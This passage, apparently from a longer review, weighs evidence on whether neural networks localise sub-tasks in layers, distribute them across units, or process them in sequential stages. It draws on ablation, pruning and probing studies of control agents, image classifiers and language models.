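The six results come from three networks, each trained on one task. The table shows that the pendulum network tolerates damage to its second layer better than damage to its first, and that the balancing network does the reverse. Broca could hope to generalise from one patient to the next because human brains share a layout, but networks trained from scratch on different tasks may not share one. Their first layers may do different work even though they have the same size and position. The table therefore doesn't show whether a network with both skills would keep them in different layers. The study contains one such network, for cart-pole swing-up, and its return fell whichever layer the experimenters damaged.

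A direct test would have used that same network and measured balancing separately, starting with the pole upright. If the first layer handles the swing-up and nothing that balancing needs, damaging that layer should leave balancing intact.

The matching test for the second layer is hard even to describe, because nobody could remove cart control from the cart-pole agent and leave the swing-up intact. The policy can only move the cart, so that is how it swings the pole up. In the pendulum task, the policy acts on the pendulum directly. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses a current version of this task, in which the inputs are the pendulum's speed of rotation and the cosine and sine of its angle, and the action is a torque. "Swing-up" therefore refers to two rather different skills, and it isn't obvious that two networks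 would store them in the same way.

The scheme omits balancing, although all three tasks require it. Meyes and colleagues list balancing among the objectives located in different parts of the network, but no pattern in the returns indicates a location for it.

The pattern could also be due to chance. Only one agent was trained on each task, so the results can't show how much two agents trained on the same task would differ. Suppose chance alone decided, separately for each layer, which of the three tasks tolerated damage best. In two of the nine possible combinations, the pendulum task would tolerate damage best in one layer and cart-pole balance would in the other. Either combination would have supported the explanation that one layer handles swing-up and the other handles cart control. A two-in-nine chance is too high for a single run to settle whether the sub-tasks are localised this way.

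The many ablations per agent do not make up for this. Neighbouring positions of the 120-unit block share 110 units, so the 29 results largely repeat one another, and all of them describe the same agent. Other agents can differ a good deal. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) studied walking controllers with an internal memory, some robust and some fragile. The fragile ones kept walking when the researchers reset that memory to zero, which the researchers took as a sign that these controllers relied more on sensory input and less on memory. Someone who tested only a fragile controller might have concluded that walking doesn't involve the memory.

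The two layers also differ in ways unrelated to skills. A 30% ablation removes 120 units from the first layer but 90 from the second. The second layer can partly compensate for damage to the first, helped by the actor's layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. No later layer can compensate for damage to the second, because it comes right before the output. These differences may well explain why both cart tasks were so sensitive to damage in the second layer, but not why the pendulum task wasn't. A possible reason is that swinging up a pendulum mostly requires full torque in one direction or the other, so a distorted output still works as long as its sign is right.

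Finally, the tasks differ in difficulty. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then fitted a linear policy, a weighted sum of the observed numbers, to its behaviour. The linear policy performed about as well as the network. If balancing needs only one weighted sum, a first layer of 400 units has far more capacity than the task requires, and losing half of them may not affect performance. The balancing agent could then be robust because its task is easy, and its robustness would not be evidence of where a network stores a swing-up.

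Because the two tasks are scored differently, equal losses on the rescaled returns also needn't mean equal damage to the skills. In cart-pole balance, the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. A damaged agent that wobbles but never drops the pole still scores 1,000, so moderate damage doesn't lower the return. In the pendulum task, the agent is penalised throughout for being away from the upright position, so every wobble lowers the score.

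Meyes and colleagues were more cautious in their conclusion than in their account of the results. They wrote that the universality of their findings was "strongly limited" because they had studied a single agent on three tasks, and that the implications for other networks were unclear. They planned to repeat the work on more networks and tasks.

### Swinging, stabilising and balancing inside one agent

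The study does contain evidence from within a single network. For the cart-pole swing-up agent, Meyes and colleagues recorded a layer's activations at each of the 1,000 steps of an episode and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar activations close together. An episode appears as a trail of points.

During the swing-up, the trail follows one path. When the cart reaches the end of the rail and has to reverse to absorb the pole's excess momentum, the trail jumps to a second path, which corresponds to stabilising. Balancing has two more paths, one for each direction of the cart, and the trail switches between them as the agent makes corrections. These two paths merge when the cart and pole are almost at rest and separate as soon as the pole tips again.

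The two balancing paths appear in both layers. If the first layer handled the swing-up and the second handled cart control, we would expect the layers to differ in which stages they separate, and nothing in the study suggests that they do. The maps are consistent with each layer carrying information about the current stage, but they do not support the claim that different layers handle different stages.

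Two of the study's failures also fit the inference poorly. In one, with damage apparently in the first layer, the agent swung the pole up, held it upright briefly and dropped it, then tried again. In the other, with damage in the second layer, the agent also swung the pole up and balanced it briefly, but the pole then fell and spun at high speed until the episode ended. In both cases the agent kept the initial swing-up and lost the balance, although the first layer was supposed to hold the swing-up. A slightly faulty swing-up could, however, deliver the pole with the wrong momentum and so spoil the balancing that follows, and in the first-layer case the trail did stray a little from the healthy one from the start. Two episodes are too few to settle this, but sorting all the failures by when they began would have been a more direct test than the total return.

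Meyes and colleagues were surprised that very similar situations could produce very different activations. They suggested that the network might encode time, so that the same state leads to different activations depending on when it occurs. But the actor they describe has two layers and no memory, so it always produces identical activations for identical observations and cannot encode time in this way. If two similar-looking moments of balancing produce different activations, they must differ in some input to the network, such as the direction the pole is moving, and the map may exaggerate a small difference.

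The wider problem with such maps is that the stages already exist in the movement. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, grouped the moments of simulated running and walking into phases without looking at a network's activations at all. They used only the body's state, the action, and the next state and action. To score the result they used an index that is high when each phase hands over quickly, and always to the same next phase. Its maximum is 1. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the index was 0.85, and an older version of the method reached 0.78 from the body's state alone. (It stayed below 0.03 for a two-legged walker, which remains in each phase for many steps.)

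A layer that only passes on the agent's observations would therefore also trace separate paths for separate stages. To show that the network creates the paths, researchers would have to draw the same map from the raw observations, and perhaps from an untrained network, and find the paths missing or less distinct.

At a finer scale, the cart-pole swing-up agent does show a kind of localisation, because a small part of its first layer was critical. When the group removed 5% of that layer, 20 units at a time, the return usually stayed close to that of the intact agent, but removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. The score was again the return for the whole episode, so this is not evidence that those 40 units handle the swing-up in particular.

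Meyes and colleagues concluded that, for this task, units contribute as members of a larger group rather than as specialists. In the intact agent, the activations of single units correlated only weakly with the agent's actions, and ablations that produced strong correlations usually lowered the return. For the pendulum, by contrast, stronger correlations went along with higher returns. These comparisons are hard to interpret, because an agent that has dropped its pole faces different situations and takes different actions, which alone would change the correlations.

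### Several copies, or several tasks in one network

In an earlier paper, *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Meyes and two colleagues avoided one of these weaknesses by training a robot controller from scratch five times. The robot had to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. The researchers ablated ten groups of units in each copy's second-to-last layer, then sorted the 50 groups into six types by how the robot's movements changed. Every type included groups from at least four of the five copies, so similar roles recurred from one training run to the next.

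The recurring effect, however, was fairly simple. Removing a group of units shifted the output in one direction whatever the picture showed, for instance always to the right. Units that feed the output directly will tend to do this anyway, since each adds to the steering command with a fixed weight. No single removal destroyed the robot's ability to make a given movement, because other groups also contributed to it. The experiment also covered just one layer, so it can't show whether different layers have different functions.

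A fairer test of localisation in layers needs one network that has learned several tasks. Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built one in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), before the control study appeared. Their simulated rat has 38 controllable joints and other movable parts, and a camera on its head. A single network controls it in four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, escaping from a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice with a forepaw, 0.8 seconds apart. The network receives no task label, so it has to identify the task from the camera images.

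Sensory signals first enter a part called the core, whose output goes to a policy module of one to three layers that produces the movements. Activity in the core typically changed over one to ten seconds and differed clearly between tasks. Activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second and was more similar across tasks when the rat made similar movements.

Merel and colleagues then intervened during the ball-touching task, in two trained copies of the network. Between the first touch and the second, they held selected units at their average values. Doing this to 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump the rat used to reach the ball. Doing it to units in the core left the jump mostly intact, but the rat sometimes missed its target. They also overwrote a layer's activity with a recording from a spin. This could make the rat spin, and worked more reliably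 in layers nearer the output. In the core it rarely worked, and tended to produce sporadic dashes instead.

This is evidence, from redirection as well as damage, that different layers of one network do different things. But the researchers trained the core to predict future reward and blocked the policy's training signal from reaching it, so the design imposed part of the division in advance. Damage close to the output may also disrupt movement more in any network. And the division that Merel and colleagues found does not separate sub-tasks, because the core carried the context for all four tasks and the policy layers turned it into movement for all four.

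No one seems to have directly replicated the control study, either with several agents per task or with the swing-up and the balancing scored separately in one agent. Meyes's dissertation brought the classifier and control work together. In its chapter on the experiments, *Research Studies*, Meyes (2022) describes their aim as applying the approach of neuroscience to artificial networks. Meyes still states the conclusion in a broader form, saying in the Wuppertal interview that the work showed which parts of a network are responsible for recognising individual digits or for balancing a pendulum rod. The ablations by class offer some support for the claim about digits, while the claim about the pendulum rests on the comparison of three agents.

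More recently, researchers studying control have looked for skills in single units instead of layers. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ranked all the units of an agent outside its last layer by how well each one's activation predicted success, for example at opening a drawer with a robot arm. A unit scores high if, when the agent is doing well, its activation is usually above its own average or usually below it. When the agent went on to learn another task, the researchers slowed changes to the top-ranked units, so that a unit with a score of 0.9, for instance, received 2% of its normal update. Together with occasional rehearsal of old experience, this helped agents keep earlier skills while learning new ones, and it outperformed existing methods on robot-arm tasks and Atari games.

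The ranking is useful and suggests that some units matter more than others for keeping a skill. But it is based on correlation, so a unit that only detects that the drawer is already open would score well too. The ranking also ignores layers, so the top-ranked units could all be in one layer or scattered across the whole network.

Other work builds localisation into the network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalised long-distance connections while training policy networks, so that units grouped into modules. It then detected the modules automatically and altered their parameters to see what each module did. Such a network is easier to analyse, but the results don't show whether a policy trained without the penalty, like the pole-swinging actor of 2020, would form similar modules.

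## The case for distribution across units and layers

If one layer carried out a sub-task alone, removing that layer should make the network fail at it. On the distribution view, trained networks rarely contain such a layer, although the parts that share a sub-task may contribute unequally. Removing one part should therefore weaken many abilities slightly and seldom eliminate one completely.

### Networks that survive the loss of a layer

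Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested the effect of deleting parts of a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The network consists mostly of 54 blocks, each a short run of layers with a residual connection around it. They deleted the layers in one block at a time, left its residual connection in place and did no further training. For most blocks, the error rate did not noticeably change. It rose modestly when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. In a plain 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

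They explained the difference by counting the paths from input to output. If y₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are the corrections that two blocks compute, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output by skipping both blocks, passing through only the first, passing through only the second, or passing through both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network removes its only path.

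Losing half the paths sounds serious, but a deletion mainly closes the long ones, and these seem to matter least. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the training signal reached the first layer through paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. If a researcher deletes d of n blocks, the share of paths through x blocks that stays open is

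C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. Deleting one of the 54 blocks leaves open 91% of the paths through 5 blocks and 69% of those through 17. Deleting ten leaves 34% and 1.5%. With ten blocks gone the error rate was about 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network, and deleting twenty did severe damage. So the network tolerates the loss of almost any single block, but not of many at once.

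Veit and colleagues compared this to an ensemble, a set of separate networks whose predictions are averaged, so that losing one member costs little. The comparison is loose. As Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, point out, the paths share their weights and so are not independent. Dherin and Munn also worked out a formula for the output. If each block adds λF(z) to its input z, where λ is a small number, a stack of blocks computes

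z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

The first sum has one term for each block acting alone. The second has one term for each pair of blocks, which describes how the correction from block i changes what a later block j adds. The remaining terms involve larger sets of blocks.

How much these larger sets matter is something researchers can measure. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, switched off every possible combination of blocks in two image classifiers, one with 8 blocks and one with 16. If the reduced networks were voting independently, their average output should resemble that of the full network. It picked the same class as the full network for only 0.6% of the images in the smaller classifier and 2.5% in the larger one. They then calculated how much of the output appears only when a particular set of blocks works together. For two blocks, A and B, this is

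joint effect = output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

If the score for a class is 1 with neither block, 2 with either one alone and 6 with both, the joint effect is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. The same kind of subtraction works for larger sets. Yan and colleagues squared the joint effects and added them up by set size. The totals were largest for sets of five blocks in the smaller classifier and ten in the larger. In the smaller one, sets of up to three blocks accounted for only 14% of the overall total.

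This counts against the ensemble comparison and is fairly good evidence for the distribution view, because the output depends mostly on what many blocks do together. The strongest sets were also largely the same across images, although images of the same class shared somewhat more of them. However, many of these measurements come from networks with most of their blocks missing. The remaining blocks then receive inputs that never occur in normal use, which may exaggerate the joint effects.

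Some more recent networks show similar tolerance. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model. For 21 of them, removing that layer alone raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by less than 0.5. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed 10 of the 40 blocks of DINOv2, a large image model, choosing those that changed their input least. The model kept 98.4% of its accuracy without retraining. But ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy when they removed one block, and its accuracy fell to 3.3% after they removed four. DeiT-Base, which has the same design but was trained differently, withstood about twice as many removals. All these models have residual connections, so depth and training evidently also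 affect how robust a network is.

If a network still works after a block is deleted, that is also weaker evidence for distribution than it first appears. Another block may do the same job, as in the arrow network described earlier, or later blocks may compensate for the loss.

Another problem is that Veit and colleagues reported overall error, which can hide the loss of a single class when there are many. Their main experiment had ten classes, so the complete loss of one would still be obvious, and the result does count against the idea that any single block is solely responsible for recognising a class. In their second experiment, which had a thousand classes, the same loss would raise overall error by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a graph.

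### Class-selective units and what an average hides

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They removed units one at a time and compared the damage to performance with each unit's class selectivity. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on ten classes of photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They found no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

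Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one unit in its fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

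Both results follow from the same arithmetic. Each class had equally many test photographs, so

overall loss = (loss on class 1 + loss on class 2 + … + loss on class 365) / 365

A unit can be very important to a few classes and look unimportant on average, because the overall score averages over 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points, which is half of the overall loss. Even if removing a unit took one class from perfect accuracy to zero, the overall score would drop by less than 0.3 points. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss.

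Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points for over half of the units in the layer, so the bed unit was not a rare exception. The largest of 365 per-class drops will be large even by chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than removing single units did. The more selective a unit was, the more accuracy its worst-hit class tended to lose. Morcos and colleagues were right about overall accuracy, but their result does not show that selective units are unimportant.

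Still, calling this strict localisation would be a stretch. The bed unit serves at least two classes, and the network can still recognise some photographs of both without it. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, the first five removals lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and the first ten by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. So a class depends heavily on perhaps ten or fifteen units, some of which serve other classes too. This looks much like the overlapping patterns that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described in 1986, except that the units contribute very unequally.

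Pooling the layers can hide a relationship, just as averaging over classes can. Suppose units in a network's first layer have selectivities of 0.1 to 0.3 and removing them lowers accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 to 0.8 and removing them lowers it by 0 to 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective units may be the more important ones. Yet across the whole network, high selectivity goes with low importance, because the second layer is both more selective and less important. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) found it in small networks without convolutions, averaging over at least 35 trained copies of each. It probably does not explain everything in the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their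 convolutional network separately and found a negative correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones.

In a later experiment, *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) manipulated selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that penalised class-selective units. In one network, this reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. In another, the penalty raised accuracy by more than two points. Rewarding selectivity instead made every network worse. A classifier can evidently work with units that each respond to many classes, which is strong support for the distribution view. But a network trained without the penalty may still rely on its selective units.

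Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of their network in which they applied dropout, which switches off random units during training, to half the channels of the fifth convolutional layer. Single units in that layer then mattered much less to any one class, while those in the fourth layer mattered more. So how localised a class is can depend as much on the training method as on the task.

### Groups that the layers do not define

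There is no obvious reason for a network's sub-tasks to correspond to single units or whole layers, even though these are convenient to remove. A group of units spread over several layers might carry out a sub-task instead. Hod and colleagues looked for such groups in image classifiers whose training did not encourage them.

They represented each network as a graph, with one point for each unit. The strength of the link between two units was either the size of the weight connecting them or how closely their activations rose and fell together. An algorithm then divided the graph into 16 groups for the smaller networks and 32 for the largest, so that links were strong within groups and weak between them. One version allowed groups to extend over many layers, while the other divided each layer separately.

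To test whether the groups were meaningful, Hod and colleagues switched each one off and compared the damage with that from switching off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The layers had to match because damage varies a good deal between them, so the researchers split groups that crossed layers into single-layer pieces before testing them.

In every network tested this way, unusually many groups were more important than their random counterparts, but the typical group stood out less. In VGG-16, a large classifier without residual connections, removing a typical group reduced accuracy roughly 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as removing a random one, depending on how the algorithm had formed the groups. In ResNet18, which has residual connections, removing a typical group reduced accuracy slightly less than removing a random one.

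The groups did not correspond to classes. Removing one usually spread the losses more evenly over the classes than removing a random group did. In VGG-16, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes was a fifth to a third narrower. The units within a group tended to share visual features. When Hod and colleagues generated an image to activate all of a group's units as strongly as possible, they usually succeeded better with these groups than with random ones.

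A reasonable interpretation is that connected units work together to detect features that many classes need, such as a texture or a shape. The sub-task of detecting a feature could then be fairly localised, while the sub-task of recognising a class is distributed over many groups. The experiment provides little evidence about groups that span layers, because no test removed an entire one. If a sub-task depends on units in layers 3, 5 and 8, removing only those in layer 5 may have little effect. Layer-by-layer partitions gave much the same results as network-wide ones, so there is no evidence here against dividing the network at layer boundaries.

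### Skills that removal cannot separate

A company might want to keep a large model's ability to write code and delete everything else. If skills were localised, engineers could easily do this by removing the units that other skills use. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this in *On the creation of narrow AI* and found that skills are often not confined to a removable set of components.

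Their clearest test used an artificial task with known sub-tasks. The input is a string of 24 ones and zeros. The first six are switches, and each switch has three of the other 18 digits assigned to it. The network has to report whether the digits assigned to all the switches that are on contain, in total, an odd number of ones. The networks learned switches 0, 1 and 2, alone and in combination, and likewise switches 3, 4 and 5. The two groups of switches share no digits, so a network could keep the two skills in separate units.

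Often, some units mattered to sub-tasks from both families. Michaud and colleagues ranked the units by their importance to the skill combining switches 0, 1 and 2, then removed as many of the least important as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little training. In many networks, they could also restore part of the other combined skill, but in others that skill was lost permanently. The networks differed in width and random starting weights, but the overlap varied a lot even among networks of the same width, so the task alone did not determine whether skills were localised or distributed.

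Michaud and colleagues could make a skill easier to isolate by training the network further with a penalty called the group lasso. The extra training used only examples of the skill they wanted to keep, and minimised

prediction error + λ × (size of unit 1 + size of unit 2 + …)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The size of a unit is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, counting the weights that lead into it and out of it as well as its constant. Two weights of 3 and 4 in the same unit cost √(9 + 16) = 5, but the same two weights in different units cost 3 + 4 = 7. Training therefore favours solutions that use few units, and pushes the weights of the others towards zero.

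After 10,000 steps of this training, the network kept the wanted skill with far fewer units, and Michaud and colleagues could no longer restore the unwanted skill, no matter how many units they removed. The result is useful for making narrow models, but it is more limited as evidence about localisation, because the penalty gathered one skill into a few units while the network was losing the other. The experiment didn't test whether both skills could have moved into separate sets of units and kept working.

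Michaud and colleagues also removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. In one version, they removed the half of the neurons that appeared least important for Python, along with a fifth of the numbers in the running sum that the residual connections carry. In another, they removed the same amounts at random. The first version was better initially, but after about 5,400 steps of further training it matched the original model, and the randomly pruned version was almost exactly as good. They took this as a sign that the model has no clear division between "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. They may be right, but the further training could also have rebuilt whatever the random removal destroyed.

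Other work on language models has found more localisation. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that models specialised for one task collapsed after losing about 10% of their neurons, if those neurons were the most important to the task. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed largely stable. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Many abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, depended on small sets of heads, while some other heads were necessary for many tasks.

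These results count against the extreme claim that every part of a network serves every sub-task. They are weaker evidence against the claim that sub-tasks are distributed across layers, because an ability can depend on a small set of heads or neurons scattered over the whole depth of a model.

### Layers of unequal importance

Layers are not interchangeable, even on the strongest version of the distribution view. Veit and colleagues found that deleting the blocks that reduce resolution did more harm than deleting others, and in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, damage to early layers did more harm than damage to later ones. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* reports that removing four random layers from the language model Mistral left a perplexity anywhere from 8.7 to 134.7, depending on the layers removed.

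A layer can be important without carrying out any particular sub-task. The network uses edges to recognise every class, so damaging an early layer that detects them lowers accuracy on all classes. Similarly, every later layer depends on the output of a layer that changes the image's resolution.

The reversal that Meyes and co-workers found for one class in VGG-19 is the hardest evidence to reconcile with distribution. If the reversal holds up with more photographs, that class depended unusually heavily on one layer. This would still be compatible with distribution, which allows layers to contribute unequally, as long as other layers also contribute to the class and that layer also serves other classes.

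## The case for stages that follow one another through the layers

If a network works in successive stages, each layer performs one step of a computation rather than handling a particular class or skill. In an image classifier, an early layer might detect edges, a later one combine them into wheels and windows, and one near the output distinguish a car from a bus. Every photograph goes through all of these steps, whatever it shows.

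The staged view leads to different predictions from the localisation view. If layer 12 were where the network recognised cars, damaging it would impair recognition of cars but not of cats. If the layer combined edges into parts, the damage would affect every class with recognisable parts. The staged view also implies that intermediate results should appear partway through the network, though they may fade once later layers have used them, and that running the layers in a different order should worsen performance. In a policy, all the stages occur while the network computes a single action, so they are not the successive goals of an agent that collects one key after another.

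### From edges to objects

In 2016 Alain and Bengio asked whether the layers of a residual network repeat much the same operation, refining the result a little each time, or change the representation more fundamentally. They attached a probe to each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained each probe to predict the class. The error fell from 94% after the first block to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, and rose only once along the way, by one point.

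The steady fall in error is compatible with sub-tasks being either localised or distributed. Every probe had to predict the final class, so the results show how well the class could be predicted from each layer, but not what the layer was doing. ResNet-50 reduces the image's resolution at three places, where a change of representation would be most likely, but the error dropped sharply at only one of them, by ten points.

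*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a better idea of what the layers contain. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. In every layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between the patches. Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the paper used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features. People then labelled 200 features per layer in three models, 6,600 in total.

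Colours and lines were common in the early layers, while object parts and whole objects became more common towards the output. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the grid of patches. Another, five layers later, responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. The features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included features that responded to the space between two objects and to the vanishing point of a scene.

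To test whether later layers build their features out of earlier ones, which labels alone can't show, the researchers switched off selected features in one layer and measured how much the connected features in later layers weakened. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the reduction was about 54% in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random selections. The later features depended on those particular earlier ones, although switching off random features also weakened them considerably.

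Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, followed a single piece of evidence through the layers. One of their image collections shows water birds mostly over water and land birds mostly over land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. They prepared each picture with and without such a cue. Then, one layer at a time, they ran the original picture but replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the altered picture, and measured the share of the cue's influence on the answer that this undid (the patching effect). They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location. In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the images, the share of the difference at the cue's location declined first, while patching there still worked. Patching stopped working later, at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network.

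By then the cue still influenced the answer, but its influence had moved elsewhere in the network. This is good evidence that the network first represents the water as a feature of one part of the picture and later uses it in a judgement about the whole. However, the architecture guarantees some of this result. Vision transformers usually take their answer from a separate summary token, so patching only the image patches in the last layer could not change the answer. The depth at which patching fails is more informative, and it varied from picture to picture. For ResNet-50 on pictures of cars, the middle half of the cases ranged from 57% to 75% of the network's depth.

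### Finding the opposite, then capitalising it

The steps are easier to name in language models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, built 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and then capitalising it. The prompt contains five worked examples, like "good" followed by "Bad", without the intermediate answer, and then a new word. For "fast", the first step alone gives "slow", the second alone gives "Fast", and both give "Slow", so a wrong answer can reveal which step is missing.

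They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. All four are transformers that process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches.

The first experiment blocked attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards, so that only earlier layers could attend to them. Yang and colleagues ran 500 prompts per task for every possible starting layer, and repeated this with five random seeds. A block that begins at the first layer leaves the model with no information about what the task is, while one that begins near the last layer comes too late to remove the information it needs. When the block began in between, the models tended to give the answer to only one step, such as "slow" when the full answer was "Slow". As the block began deeper in the network, these partial answers became rarer and correct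 ones more common, so the two curves crossed in an X. If the models had picked up the whole task at once, their answers would have gone straight from useless to correct.

This shows when a model has picked up each instruction, which may be well before it carries the instruction out. To find when the model carries it out, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and ranks the tokens that the model would then predict. The lens needs no training, so it can't memorise answers as a probe can. Each candidate answer scores 1 divided by its rank, so the top token scores 1 and the tenth scores 0.1.

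One task was to name a country's capital in lower case. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary form of the name, such as "Paris", rose in the lens's ranking. A few layers later, the lower-case form ranked higher. Yang and colleagues report the same kind of shift across their tasks.

In a third experiment they tried to transfer single steps. They averaged a layer's activations at the last token over 100 two-step prompts, then inserted the average into prompts that called for only one of the steps and contained no examples. The score was

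strength = (accuracy with the patch − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A strength of 1 means that the patch replaced the examples completely. Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Two-step task | Strength for the first step | Strength for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite, then capitalise it | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
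| Name a landmark's country, then translate it into French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Choose the last country in a list, then name its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |

Yang and colleagues give an average strength of 0.66, but that covers six selected tasks. Over all 15, the average is 0.60 for this model and between 0.48 and 0.57 for the other three. The averages also hide a large difference between the two steps of a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, whenever one step was to look up a fact or a related word, that step transferred with a strength of at least 0.88, whether it came first or second, while the other step never exceeded 0.49. This is good evidence that the model represents the lookup step in a reusable form, but much weaker evidence that it does so for the other step. The experiment also can't show which step the model performs first, because each strength comes from whichever layer worked best for that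 step.

This could still count as localisation, with opposites handled in the middle layers and capitalisation in later ones. Two of the 15 tasks could test this, because naming a capital city is the first step in one and the second in the other. If particular layers hold that skill, it should appear at the same depth in both tasks, but if the layers carry out the steps in order, it should appear later when it is the second step. The study doesn't report this comparison.

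The results were less clear-cut in a more realistic trial. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, 69 requests with several constraints on the answer, and blocked attention only to the constraints. Another language model graded the results from 0 to 10. Scores for the output format rose steeply as the block's starting layer moved from 17 to 20. Scores for required content and for tone rose gradually, with no clear point at which the model had picked up the constraint. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp X is partly due to using tasks with two very different steps.

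The larger gap in the evidence is that the model may not use an intermediate answer just because we can read it. A direct test would change "slow" to "hot" in the middle layers and check whether the model then answers "Hot". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that models rely on these intermediate answers. It used the logit lens to look for them in other two-step tasks, and their visibility accounted for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. A model can apparently get such a task right without any intermediate answer that the lens can detect.

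### A band of sensitive middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) added interventions in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They first looked for where a model moves from particular words to the pattern behind them. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share a pattern but no words, so a probe trained on one set of words and tested on the other can succeed only by detecting the pattern. In the middle layers, this probe became more accurate while a probe for the visible word became less accurate.

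They then skipped one layer at a time as the model worked on school maths problems, and measured how much the corrections computed by each later layer changed. Skipping middle layers caused the largest changes. This was still true when they skipped a layer only while the model read the question and kept it while the model wrote the answer, so the later layers must have been relying on something the middle layers had produced during reading. In Gemma3-12B-IT they also switched off attention heads. Removing the heads they had identified as combining information reduced accuracy the most, and removing random heads reduced it less.

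The same broad pattern appeared in all five models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. But they identified the important heads from only ten maths problems, so the boundaries of the band may be different for other material. A large change in later layers also shows that something important was lost, but not which step of the reasoning it was.

### Networks that tolerate a different order

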